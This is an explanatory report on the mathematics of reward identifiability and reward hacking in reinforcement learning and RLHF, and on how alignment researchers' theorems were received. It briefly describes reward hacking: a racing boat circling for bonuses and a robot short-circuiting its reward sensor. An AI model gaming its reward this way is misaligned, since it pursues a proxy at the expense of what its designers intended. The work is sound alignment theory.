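# Reward identifiability and reward hacking: the formal theory from AI alignment researchers and its reception in machine-learning theory

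## What are these theorems about?

Reward identifiability and reward hacking are subjects in the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Identifiability is how precisely the reward can be inferred from an agent's behaviour or a person's stated preferences. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on an imperfect reward scores well on it while doing badly at what its designers wanted. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a boat in a racing game that circled for bonus items and ignored the course. Since about 2017, researchers who work on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend) have proved theorems on both subjects. The theorems use a few definitions, and an example with two states is enough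 to explain most of them.

### Decision processes, value and occupancy

The usual setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a starting distribution, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards, and the value of a policy, J(π), is its expected return.

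In a simple example with two states, A and B, an agent starts in A and can stay or switch at each step. Both actions are deterministic. The reward is 1 for staying in A, 2 for staying in B and 0 for switching, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. An agent that never leaves A gets a discounted value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent that switches immediately and then stays in B gets 0 on the first step and 2 on every later step, for a discounted value of 18. No policy does better, so the agent that never leaves A has a regret of 8, the value it loses compared with the best policy.

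The occupancy measure of a policy, η, records the discounted number of times that the agent can expect to take each action in each state. For three policies in the example it looks like this (none of them ever switches out of B):

| Policy | Stay in A | Switch from A | Stay in B | Value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay in A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Switch at once, then stay in B | 0 | 1 | 9 | 18 | 0 |
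| Toss a coin in A each step, stay in B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 8.18 | 17.27 | 0.73 |

To get the value in any row, multiply the three occupancies by their rewards (1, 0 and 2) and add. This works in every MDP, because one can reorder the sum that defines the expected return, grouping the terms by state and action instead of by time step:

J(π) = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) · R(s, a) = Σₛ,ₐ R(s, a) · η(s, a)

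A policy's value is the inner product of two vectors, the reward and the policy's occupancy. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis at Oxford, points out that evaluating a policy therefore splits into a step that does not involve the reward and a step that is linear. This turns questions about rewards into questions about geometry, and much of the later theory uses this.

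In some papers, the reward also depends on the next state. In a fixed environment this doesn't affect the value, because the reward can be averaged over the possible next states. It matters when the same reward is used in an environment with different transitions.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of recovering an agent's reward from its policy or from samples of its behaviour. This requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the agent's behaviour depends on its reward, and three such models are standard.

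The simplest model assumes that the agent is optimal. A less strict model is Boltzmann rationality, in which the agent usually picks good actions and sometimes picks worse ones. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where the temperature α sets how random its choices are. In state A of the example, switching has a Q of 18 and staying has a Q of 17.2, so the agent leaves A with probability 0.69 on each step at α = 1 and 0.98 at α = 0.2. As α shrinks towards zero, the agent becomes optimal.

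The remaining model is maximum causal entropy. Here the agent maximises its expected return plus a bonus, α times the entropy (the randomness) of its action choice at every step. The resulting policy has the same exponential form, but a "soft" Q replaces the ordinary one and counts future randomness as income:

Qsoft(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ α log Σₐ′ exp(Qsoft(s′, a′)/α) ]

The two noisy models are easy to confuse, but they predict different behaviour. With the same rewards and α = 1, the entropy-maximising agent leaves A with probability 0.59, while the Boltzmann-rational agent leaves with probability 0.69. The entropy-maximising agent's options in A are nearly tied, so it loses little by acting randomly there, and it collects a larger entropy bonus by staying. An observer who saw the 0.59 and assumed Boltzmann rationality would estimate the gap between the two actions as 0.35 instead of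 0.8.

Even with the right model and perfect data, the reward usually remains uncertain. Suppose the observer sees the agent leave A at once and settle in B, and correctly assumes that it is optimal. If a and b are the rewards for staying in A and B, and the reward for switching is fixed at zero, the behaviour is optimal whenever b ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0.9b. The true rewards, a = 1 and b = 2, satisfy these conditions, but so do a = 1 and b = 200. The conditions also allow a = −1 and b = 0, which describe an agent that has no liking for B and only wants to leave A, and a = b = 0, which describes an agent that is indifferent to everything.

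The founders of IRL knew this. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, three pages at the learning-theory conference COLT, had already observed that the problem is ill-posed, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called the difficulty degeneracy and characterised the full set of rewards that fit an optimal policy. For rewards that depend only on the state, a policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

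(Pπ − Pₐ)(I − γPπ)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every component. Pπ and Pₐ are the matrices of transition probabilities under the policy and under action a, and (I − γPπ)⁻¹R is the value of following π from each state. The inequality therefore holds when deviating to a for a single step never pays. Since it is linear in R, the compatible rewards form a convex set, and R = 0 is always in it.

Ng and Russell chose one reward from the set using a rule of thumb that favours rewards that separate the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sought to shrink the set instead. They set aside constant rewards, which make all behaviour optimal, and changes of scale or offset, which don't change any decision. The remaining ambiguity arises when two substantively different sets of incentives explain the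 same behaviour in one environment. A small number of experiments can eliminate this ambiguity if the experimenter can choose the environments in which to observe the agent.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) repeats that zero reward is always a solution, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still introduces the problem as ill-posed. The alignment researchers set out to measure this ambiguity, which was already known. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier researchers had acknowledged the problem for most kinds of data but had not worked out its extent.

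### Learning a reward from comparisons

People can also state what they prefer, and developers of language models took this approach. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic method, known as RLHF, in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons between pairs of answers and fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a numerical score. Finally, they train the language model by reinforcement learning to produce answers that score highly. InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that established this method for language models, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final step. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

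The link from scores to comparisons is nearly always the Bradley-Terry model. If answers i and j have scores rᵢ and rⱼ, the probability that a judge prefers i is

P(i preferred to j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

In the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of zero gives 50%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, adjusting it to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Bradley-Terry is therefore also a behavioural model, but of judges rather than demonstrators. Lambert remarks that reward modelling and IRL share the same high-level problem, although people often treat them as separate fields.

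In the last step the developers do not maximise the score alone. They subtract a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference policy πref, which is normally the model as it stood before this step. For a prompt x and an answer y, the objective is

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ πref)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence in the second term is the average, over answers drawn from π, of log(π(y|x)/πref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and large when π often gives answers that πref would rarely give. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adopts the same objective. Its exact maximiser is the policy with π(y|x) proportional to πref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). When β is small, the penalty may do little to limit the effect of errors in the reward model. If the reward model overrates an answer by one point, the odds of that answer against any correctly scored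 one go up by a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

In MDP terms, the prompt is the state, the whole answer is a single action, and the episode ends there. The occupancy measure reduces to the probability of each answer, weighted by how often its prompt comes up. Expected reward is still linear in the occupancy measure, but the KL term is not, which is one reason theorems about plain reward maximisation do not automatically carry over to RLHF.

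### Two questions, and who asked them

Theorems about reward identifiability describe which rewards cannot be distinguished using the data, and whether the differences between them matter for the intended use. They mostly assume unlimited data, so any remaining uncertainty is not due to a small sample. Often the differences do not matter. For example, potential shaping changes a reward without changing which policies are optimal.

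The other question is what happens when an imperfect reward is optimised. This involves two rewards, the true reward and the proxy that stands in for it. Suppose the designer of the two-state example forgets to reward time spent in B, so that the proxy gives 1 for staying in A and 0 for anything else. Training on the proxy, starting from the coin-tossing policy, raises the proxy value from 0.91 to 10 but lowers the true value from 17.27 to 10. Two rewards form a hackable pair if a change of policy can raise the value of one while lowering the value of the other.

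Many of the same people worked on these questions. Joar Skalse did his doctorate in Oxford's computer science department under Alessandro Abate, with funding from the university's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre for research on long-run risks that has since closed. The 2023 paper on partial identifiability brought together researchers from Oxford, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and FAR AI, a non-profit research organisation. They included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who had posed the IRL problem in 1998, and Adam Gleave of FAR AI. The reward-hacking paper was a collaboration with David Krueger, then at Cambridge. These researchers belonged to the machine-learning field, though their motives were unusual within it.

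Alignment researchers wanted guarantees that hold in the worst case. Skalse separates two uses of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). A wrong reward does no harm when the goal is only to imitate a demonstrator and the imitation works, but the reward must be accurate when the goal is to find out what a person wants. No behavioural model will ever match people exactly, so researchers study how much error a model can contain before the inferred reward goes badly wrong. In *STARC*, Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2024) add that the theoretical foundations of reward learning were not yet well developed.

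Skalse and colleagues assume nothing about the path that training takes from one policy to the next. They argue that nobody understands deep reinforcement learning well enough to predict that path, and that training often stops well short of the optimum. So they ask only whether some change of policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward. A theorem of this kind can show that such a change exists, but not that training is likely to produce it. They concede that their definitions are conservative, and they leave probabilistic versions to future work.

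### Four degrees of reception

A theorem can be correct without other researchers ever using it. This report distinguishes four degrees of reception, and focuses mainly on reception among learning theorists, the researchers who prove sample-complexity, regret or convergence guarantees for learning algorithms.

1. The result appears at a main venue. This shows that reviewers thought it sound and interesting, and not much else. The core papers clear this bar easily: they appeared at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI between 2022 and 2024, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Skalse and Abate, won an Outstanding Paper award at AAAI.
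2. Later authors cite the result as background. The citation usually sits in an introduction or a survey of related work, and their own argument would stand without it.
3. Later authors use the result, or compare their own with it, in a technical argument. Cao and colleagues treat the 1999 theorem on potential shaping in this way, when they explain why shaping does not account for all the rewards behind a given policy.
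4. The result changes the question that others study. Ng and Russell's paper did this: a whole field took over its formulation of the problem, and the degeneracy along with it.

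## Can a goal be read off behaviour when the agent's rationality is unknown?

In the two-state example, the agent's reward remained uncertain even though the observer knew the agent was optimal. With people, the observer doesn't know the behavioural model either. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes the student is rational apart from random noise cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. An observer who assumes the student overvalues short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night.

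Armstrong and Mindermann wrote *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) at the Future of Humanity Institute and published it at NeurIPS in 2018. They proved that if an observer assumes nothing about an agent's rationality, the agent's behaviour rules out no reward. They also argued that a preference for simple explanations does not solve this problem.

### Every reward fits every policy

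Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is the planner. The planner is their term for the behavioural model, a function that takes any reward function and returns a policy. It contains all the person's skills, habits and mistakes. The observer knows the environment and the person's policy π exactly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, but does not know p or R. A pair is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

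Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof uses the planner that ignores its input and always returns π. The observer can therefore never rule out a reward, because the person might be bad at pursuing it in exactly the way that produces π. Watching the person in more environments, as Amin and Singh proposed for optimal agents, does not help, since the planner can ignore the reward in every one of them.

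Suppose a person chooses between tea and coffee every morning and always takes coffee. This is an MDP with one state and two actions. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, all of these pairs are compatible with the person's behaviour:

| Planner | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea | What a helper maximising this reward would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: takes coffee whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Either |
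| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Coffee |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| Habitual: takes coffee unless tea is better by more than 1 | 0 | 1 | Tea |

The habitual pair is the sort of explanation people give of each other. Armstrong and Mindermann call the other three pairs degenerate, and the same method constructs them for any policy. The indifferent planner produces the policy whatever the reward, and is paired with a reward of zero. The greedy planner is paired with a reward function, Rπ, that assigns 1 to the action the person takes in each state and 0 to every other action. The anti-greedy planner is paired with −Rπ.

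The greedy pair looks like common sense in a task with a single state, but not in a longer one. If someone driving to the station gets lost, Rπ assigns reward to every turn they take, including the wrong ones, and none to catching the train. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, a post on an alignment forum, uses the same construction to show that any policy maximises some utility function.

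### The cost of not knowing

Not knowing the reward does little harm if some policy does reasonably well under every candidate reward. To show that no such policy exists, Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). In that paper, each state s has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent observes only Cₛ(true reward), where the corruption function Cₛ can distort the reward in any way. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

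Their theorem covers the case in which every reward function and every corruption function is possible. Every policy then has a worst-case regret at least half as large as the worst regret that any policy could suffer. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which the true reward is 1 − R and the corruption function cancels the reversal: C⁻(x) = C(1 − x). The agent observes the same rewards in both environments, so it behaves in the same way in both. If it collects a total true reward of G over t steps in the original, it collects t − G in the mirror image. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could collect in the original. Then

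regret in the original = M − G

regret in the mirror image = (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. Applying this to the environment with the largest M − m gives the theorem. The robot cannot tell whether the shower reward or the reward for baking cakes is the fake one.

An unknown planner causes the same problem as an unknown corruption function. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. The pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) produce the same policy. A helper that learns only by watching the person will act the same way in both cases, and whatever it gains under R it loses under −R. In the tea and coffee example, if coffee is worth −1 and tea is worth 1, a helper that always serves coffee gets 2 less per cup than it would by serving tea. Choosing by coin toss limits the worst expected shortfall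 to 1 per cup, and no other rule does better.

Everitt and colleagues avoid their theorem's conclusion by adding assumptions, for example that the designers have made some states safe from corruption and that only a limited number of the others are corrupt. They also suggest giving the agent richer information about the reward, such as through inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann found that inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem. A NeurIPS 2018 reviewer saw little novelty in this part of their paper, since the planner is analogous to the corruption function, and advised more emphasis on their result about simplicity. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Alexander Turner's doctoral thesis, gives its own proof of a theorem similar to Everitt and colleagues'. If the set of possible rewards is rich enough, every policy loses at least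 half of the attainable value under some reward in the set.

### Does a preference for simple explanations help?

Theorems of this kind rarely worry practitioners, because most of the problematic hypotheses are absurd and a preference for simplicity usually rules them out. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that this preference does not rule them out here. They measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

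A program that outputs the simplest compatible pair (p, R) needs only a little extra code to apply p to R, which gives the policy π. A little more code turns π into any of the degenerate pairs. For the greedy pair, this code defines a reward that is 1 when the action equals π(s) and 0 otherwise, and a loop that searches for the action with the largest reward. Each degenerate pair is therefore longer than the simplest pair by at most a constant c, the length of the extra code. Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language "c-reasonable" if these conversions never add more than c. Proposition 7 states that in such a language, all three degenerate pairs are within c of the minimum.

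Proposition 8 states that the complexities of the true pair (p, R) and the pair (−p, −R) differ by at most c, because two minus signs turn either pair into the other. Suppose a man wants his friends to be happy but sometimes misjudges what they would like. A program of almost the same length would describe him as wanting his friends to be miserable and systematically failing to make them so.

The proofs of both propositions apply only to reasonable languages, and the definition of "reasonable" assumes most of what they need to show. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the result fails in a rigged language that encodes the sensible pair as a single symbol, and that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. The choice of language matters more here than in ordinary prediction, where enough data outweigh any fixed constant, because every compatible pair predicts the data perfectly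 and more data cannot separate them. The NeurIPS reviewer also asked for an upper bound on the constant in the draft, because the number of pairs within a given distance of the minimum grows exponentially with that distance. The final paper gives no number. In everyday programming languages the conversions take only a few lines, so the missing bound is more a gap in rigour than a reason to doubt the result.

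The simplicity argument also fails if we count running time as well as length. The indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy. The greedy planner is slower, because it runs the policy once for every action it considers. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that this slowdown nearly disappears if planners can read the source code of the reward function.

### Is the sensible explanation complex?

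Propositions 7 and 8 allow the sensible pair to be among the simplest too, in which case Occam's razor would produce a tie instead of a wrong answer. Conjecture 9 would rule this out. It states that the sensible pair is substantially more complex than the minimum, and Armstrong and Mindermann support it with informal arguments.

One argument is that human bias is detailed. In a well-known experiment on anchoring, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A sensible planner has to specify how strong this effect is in every situation, including why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, while the degenerate pairs need no such detail. People also disagree about what counts as rational, across cultures and within them, and the same person may answer differently when the questions come in another order, so a sensible pair has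 to contain information about whose judgement it reflects. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule that extracts preferences from behaviour, but they haven't found one that others accept.

These arguments make it plausible that the sensible pair is complex, but Conjecture 9 compares it with the shortest program for the person's behaviour, which is also complex. If brains represent goals and then plan how to reach them, that program might generate the behaviour in the same way, and the sensible pair would add almost no complexity. Physics has degenerate explanations too, such as an empty initial state with a single law that lists everything that happens, yet physicists have done well by looking for simple laws. But a physicist can accept any theory that makes the right predictions, whereas a helper needs to know which part of a person's behaviour expresses a goal and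 which part is error, and human minds may not divide neatly that way.

The NeurIPS reviewer called the draft's formal version of this assumption strong and unjustified, but found the authors' later explanation convincing. The assumption remains a conjecture. Even if it is false, Proposition 8 still implies that R and −R are about equally simple.

A small additional assumption, such as that people are better than useless at getting what they want, rules out the reversed reward. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward to have similar complexity, which excludes all three degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that combining the indifferent pair in some states with the greedy pair in the rest can divide the complexity between the planner and the reward in any proportion.

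In *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy tried to rule out contrived rewards in a more principled way. She scores a policy as goal-directed only if it is much more complex than the goal that explains it, so a reward that merely lists the person's actions does not count. She conjectured that the utility function of a high-scoring agent is essentially unique. After a reader questioned this, she agreed that the conjecture was false as stated, because one can set the utility to zero after any action the agent never takes. She listed possible repairs, and another reader then offered a further counterexample.

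### Evidence from speech, brains and evolution

The theorem assumes that the observer knows the person's whole policy and nothing else. Asking the person questions would add no information, because the policy already includes what they would say. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had made this explicit in a 2015 blog post, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In his "easy" problem, the observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, including how they would answer every possible question. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants, and the observer still needs a rule for when to believe the person's answers. Christiano thought this problem was wide open.

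Christiano also explained that better prediction will not solve the problem, because a perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces that person's mistakes. An AI system meant to make better decisions than people must identify and discard their mistakes, so the model of human error is, in his words, "the main affair". He accepted that simple error models work in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

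Evidence about the brain is different, because two people with the same policy can arrive at it through different internal processes. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens, and Bob is betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her action is the same either way, but her decision procedure uses the cards in the first case and Bob's confidence in the second, so an observer who could inspect the procedure could tell the two cases apart. Neither Proposition 7 nor Proposition 8 covers this kind of evidence. The observer would still have to know what the parts of the procedure mean, which is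 easy in a program with helpful variable names but hard in a brain. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, suggested to Armstrong in an online discussion that even a perfect brain model would need a rule that maps it to preferences and biases.

Evolution is another possible source of evidence, since biases may be sensible shortcuts for a creature with limited computing power in its ancestors' environment. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this approach is extremely hard to carry out in practice and wrongly assumes that people want roughly what evolution selected for.

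### Normative assumptions

People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not derive from observation, and call these normative assumptions. One of Armstrong's early examples was regret. When people think "I shouldn't have done that", an observer can treat the action as a mistake rather than something they wanted. In a later post, *Normative assumptions*, he looks for more of these assumptions in people's statements about their values, how they categorise their own emotions, and the stories they tell about themselves. His list in *Figuring out what Alice wants part I* also includes the structure of the algorithm in their heads.

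Each of these can mislead, since people also regret good decisions and lie about their values. But the assumptions do not have to determine a person's preferences on their own. In the research agenda that Armstrong discussed in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), people supply the assumptions and definitions, and the AI system does most of the inference.

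### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues, at Berkeley, tested how few assumptions are enough to infer a person's reward. They first assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. This still allows the reversed explanation, in which the person is minimising −R everywhere, so they tried two ways to exclude it. In one, the observer learns the planner from tasks where the person's reward is already known. In the other, the observer knows no rewards but assumes that the person is close to optimal.

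The planner was a neural network with a structure that imitates a standard planning algorithm. The researchers simulated 12 demonstrators moving around small grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards. Six demonstrators chose their actions without noise: one was optimal, and the others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or prone to temptation (in two versions, one of which saw the temptation coming). The other six had the same traits with Boltzmann noise added. Each method had 8,000 demonstrations. The score is the true reward that an agent collects by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum:

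| How the observer obtained the planner | Without noise | With noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network started near optimal, then trained jointly with the rewards | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Network trained jointly with the rewards from scratch | 3 | 3 | 3 |
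| Exact planning algorithm, not learned | 96 | 48 | 72 |

The model trained from scratch illustrates Theorem 1, because it predicted behaviour well even though the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72% of moves on new grids, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal.

Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the biases helps, but that the neural planner's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit. This holds for the noiseless demonstrators, where the exact algorithm scored 96 even though most of them were biased, but not for the noisy ones, where it scored about half as much as the network trained on known rewards. All the demonstrators were simulated, and Shah and colleagues admit that real people probably have different biases in different tasks.

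### Later work on rationality and reward

Since then, researchers have mostly looked for better assumptions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites Armstrong and Mindermann to justify learning the behavioural model from tasks with known rewards. Economists also use known rewards to infer what people believe. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a tennis server, who gets 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. The same paper treats a policy as the result of a discount factor, a reward and a set of beliefs, and repeats that nobody can recover all three from the policy without restrictions. It credits this result to papers from 1993 to 2002, most of them in econometrics. Those economists reached their result much earlier than Theorem 1, but it is narrower because they assumed that people maximise their expected reward given their beliefs.

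Irrationality is less of an obstacle in some settings. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study people who make yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. They prove that an observer can identify how such a person trades off the two kinds of error, even if the person decides suboptimally, and they calculate how many decisions the observer needs to see. This result is consistent with Theorem 1 because their setting excludes planners that ignore the reward.

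A bias can even be informative if the observer knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie beyond a dangerous hole. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer can't tell which one it is, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. Most of this work assumes that the person's policy stays fixed, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning.

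### Who uses the theorem?

Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of David Hume's argument that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is". The comparison is loose, because what a person wants is a fact about that person, though a hidden one. *The Specification Trap* (2025) places Hume's gap in the decision to treat facts about human behaviour as instructions for an AI system. That gap would remain even if human goals could be inferred perfectly from behaviour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and argues that preferences are the wrong target for alignment.

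Philosophers of economics have a closely related dispute. Some behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have preferred without them. Critics object that this assumes a rational agent hidden inside the person, and that nobody can carry out the reconstruction. Fumagalli answers both objections in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025).

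AI researchers mostly use the theorem to justify making assumptions. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) cites it to motivate a study of imperfect proxies, and shortens it to the claim that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences. Shah and colleagues make the most technical use of it, repeating the proof and using it to reject two versions of their own problem before settling on one that might be solvable. Neither paper uses the theorem as a step in a proof of its own, and there is little reason to, because anyone who needs it can prove it in one line.

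Theorem 1 is even less useful to learning theorists, because it applies only when no behavioural model is fixed, and their guarantees usually assume one. Even Skalse and Abate, who study errors in the behavioural model, start from the standard models.

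## Which rewards does each kind of data leave indistinguishable?

Once an observer assumes a behavioural model, the data rule out some rewards. In their 2023 paper on partial identifiability, Skalse and colleagues worked out which rewards remain for the main kinds of data that reward-learning algorithms use, such as demonstrations and comparisons, and when the remaining uncertainty matters.

### Sources of data and uses of a reward

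Skalse and colleagues treat a source of data as a function f that takes a reward and returns data, such as an agent's policy or a table of how often a judge prefers one trajectory to another. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), the data cannot distinguish the two rewards. All the rewards that produce the same data form an invariance class. Even with unlimited data, an observer can learn only which class contains the true reward.

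A use of the reward is also a function, g, which might take a reward and return an optimal policy. The use tolerates the ambiguity in the data if all rewards in the same invariance class give the same result:

whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), also g(R₁) = g(R₂)

A helper who only has to choose between serving coffee and tea does not need to know how much more the person likes coffee.

If f and g are both sources of data, the same condition means that f is at least as informative as g. Sources and uses therefore form a single ordering, with the reward itself at the top. Anything one can compute from a source comes below it and is at least as ambiguous. For example, a Boltzmann-rational policy depends on the reward only through the Q-function, so if the Q-function is too ambiguous for some purpose, the policy is too.

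### How a reward can change without changing the data

Skalse and colleagues describe an invariance class by listing the changes to a reward that leave the data the same. The oldest of these is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999 as a way to give a learning agent hints without changing which policies are optimal. It assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′.

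Suppose that in the two-state example, where γ is 0.9, the potential is 0 in A and 2 in B:

| Move | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A to B | 0 | +1.8 | 1.8 |
| Stay in B | 2 | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| B to A | 0 | −2 | −2 |

A round trip from A to B and back gains nothing from the shaping, even though the shaped reward appears to favour moving to B and penalise leaving it. Moving to B adds 1.8, and the loss of 2 for leaving comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The same cancellation happens on every trajectory, because each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, and the two amounts are equal after discounting. Only the potential of the starting state s₀ remains, so every return from s₀ falls by Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Switching to B at once and staying there now gives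 a reward of 1.8 on every step, for the same discounted return of 18 as before.

S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next state, changes how the reward for an action depends on where the action leads, but keeps the average reward the same. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as rewards of 11 and −9. An agent that maximises expected return behaves the same way under both. S′-redistribution also allows any reward for transitions that cannot happen.

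An optimality-preserving transformation keeps only the set of optimal actions. One chooses any new value Ψ(s) for each state, and then any reward R₂ for which the optimal actions achieve that value and all other actions fall short:

E[ R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s), with equality exactly when a is optimal under the original reward

In the two-state example, Ψ(A) = 5 and Ψ(B) = 0 allow a reward of 5 for moving to B, −5 for moving back, and 0 for staying put. The agent still moves to B and stays there, but the reward now comes from the move. The new reward also ranks suboptimal policies differently. Moving back and forth forever has a value of 2.6 and staying in A has a value of 0, while under the original reward the values are 0 and 10, respectively.

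The remaining changes are simpler. Positive scaling multiplies the reward by a positive constant. A zero-preserving monotonic transformation can change the rewards of individual moves, as long as it keeps their ranking and zero rewards stay zero. A mask lets the reward vary freely on some set of moves, such as impossible moves or those the agent can never reach from its starting states.

### What each kind of data determines

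Skalse and colleagues' main theorems give the invariance class for each data source. A fragment is a finite piece of a trajectory. It can start in any state and may be a single move or even empty. Equal-start shaping is potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and zero-start shaping is the case where that potential is zero.

| Data | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same | Enough to act optimally from the starting states? | Theorem |
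|---|---|---|---|
| Q-function (of a known policy, optimal or soft) | S′-redistribution | Yes | 3.1 |
| Optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Optimality-preserving transformations | Yes | 3.2 |
| Boltzmann-rational or entropy-maximising policy | S′-redistribution, potential shaping | Yes | 3.3 |
| Trajectories from either of these noisy policies | The same, and a mask of unreachable moves | Yes | 3.4 |
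| Trajectories from an optimal policy | Optimality-preserving transformations, with very loose constraints in unvisited states | Yes | 3.6 |
| Exact returns of complete trajectories | Zero-start shaping, mask of unreachable moves | Yes | 3.7 |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Mask of impossible moves | Yes | 3.8 |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Equal-start shaping, mask of unreachable moves | Yes | 3.9 |
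| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Positive scaling and a mask of impossible moves; in some environments, every zero-preserving monotonic transformation | Not always | 3.10 |
| Noiseless comparisons of complete trajectories | At least equal-start shaping, positive scaling and a mask of unreachable moves | Not always | 3.11 |
| Choices between lotteries over complete trajectories | Equal-start shaping, positive scaling, mask of unreachable moves | Yes | 3.12 |

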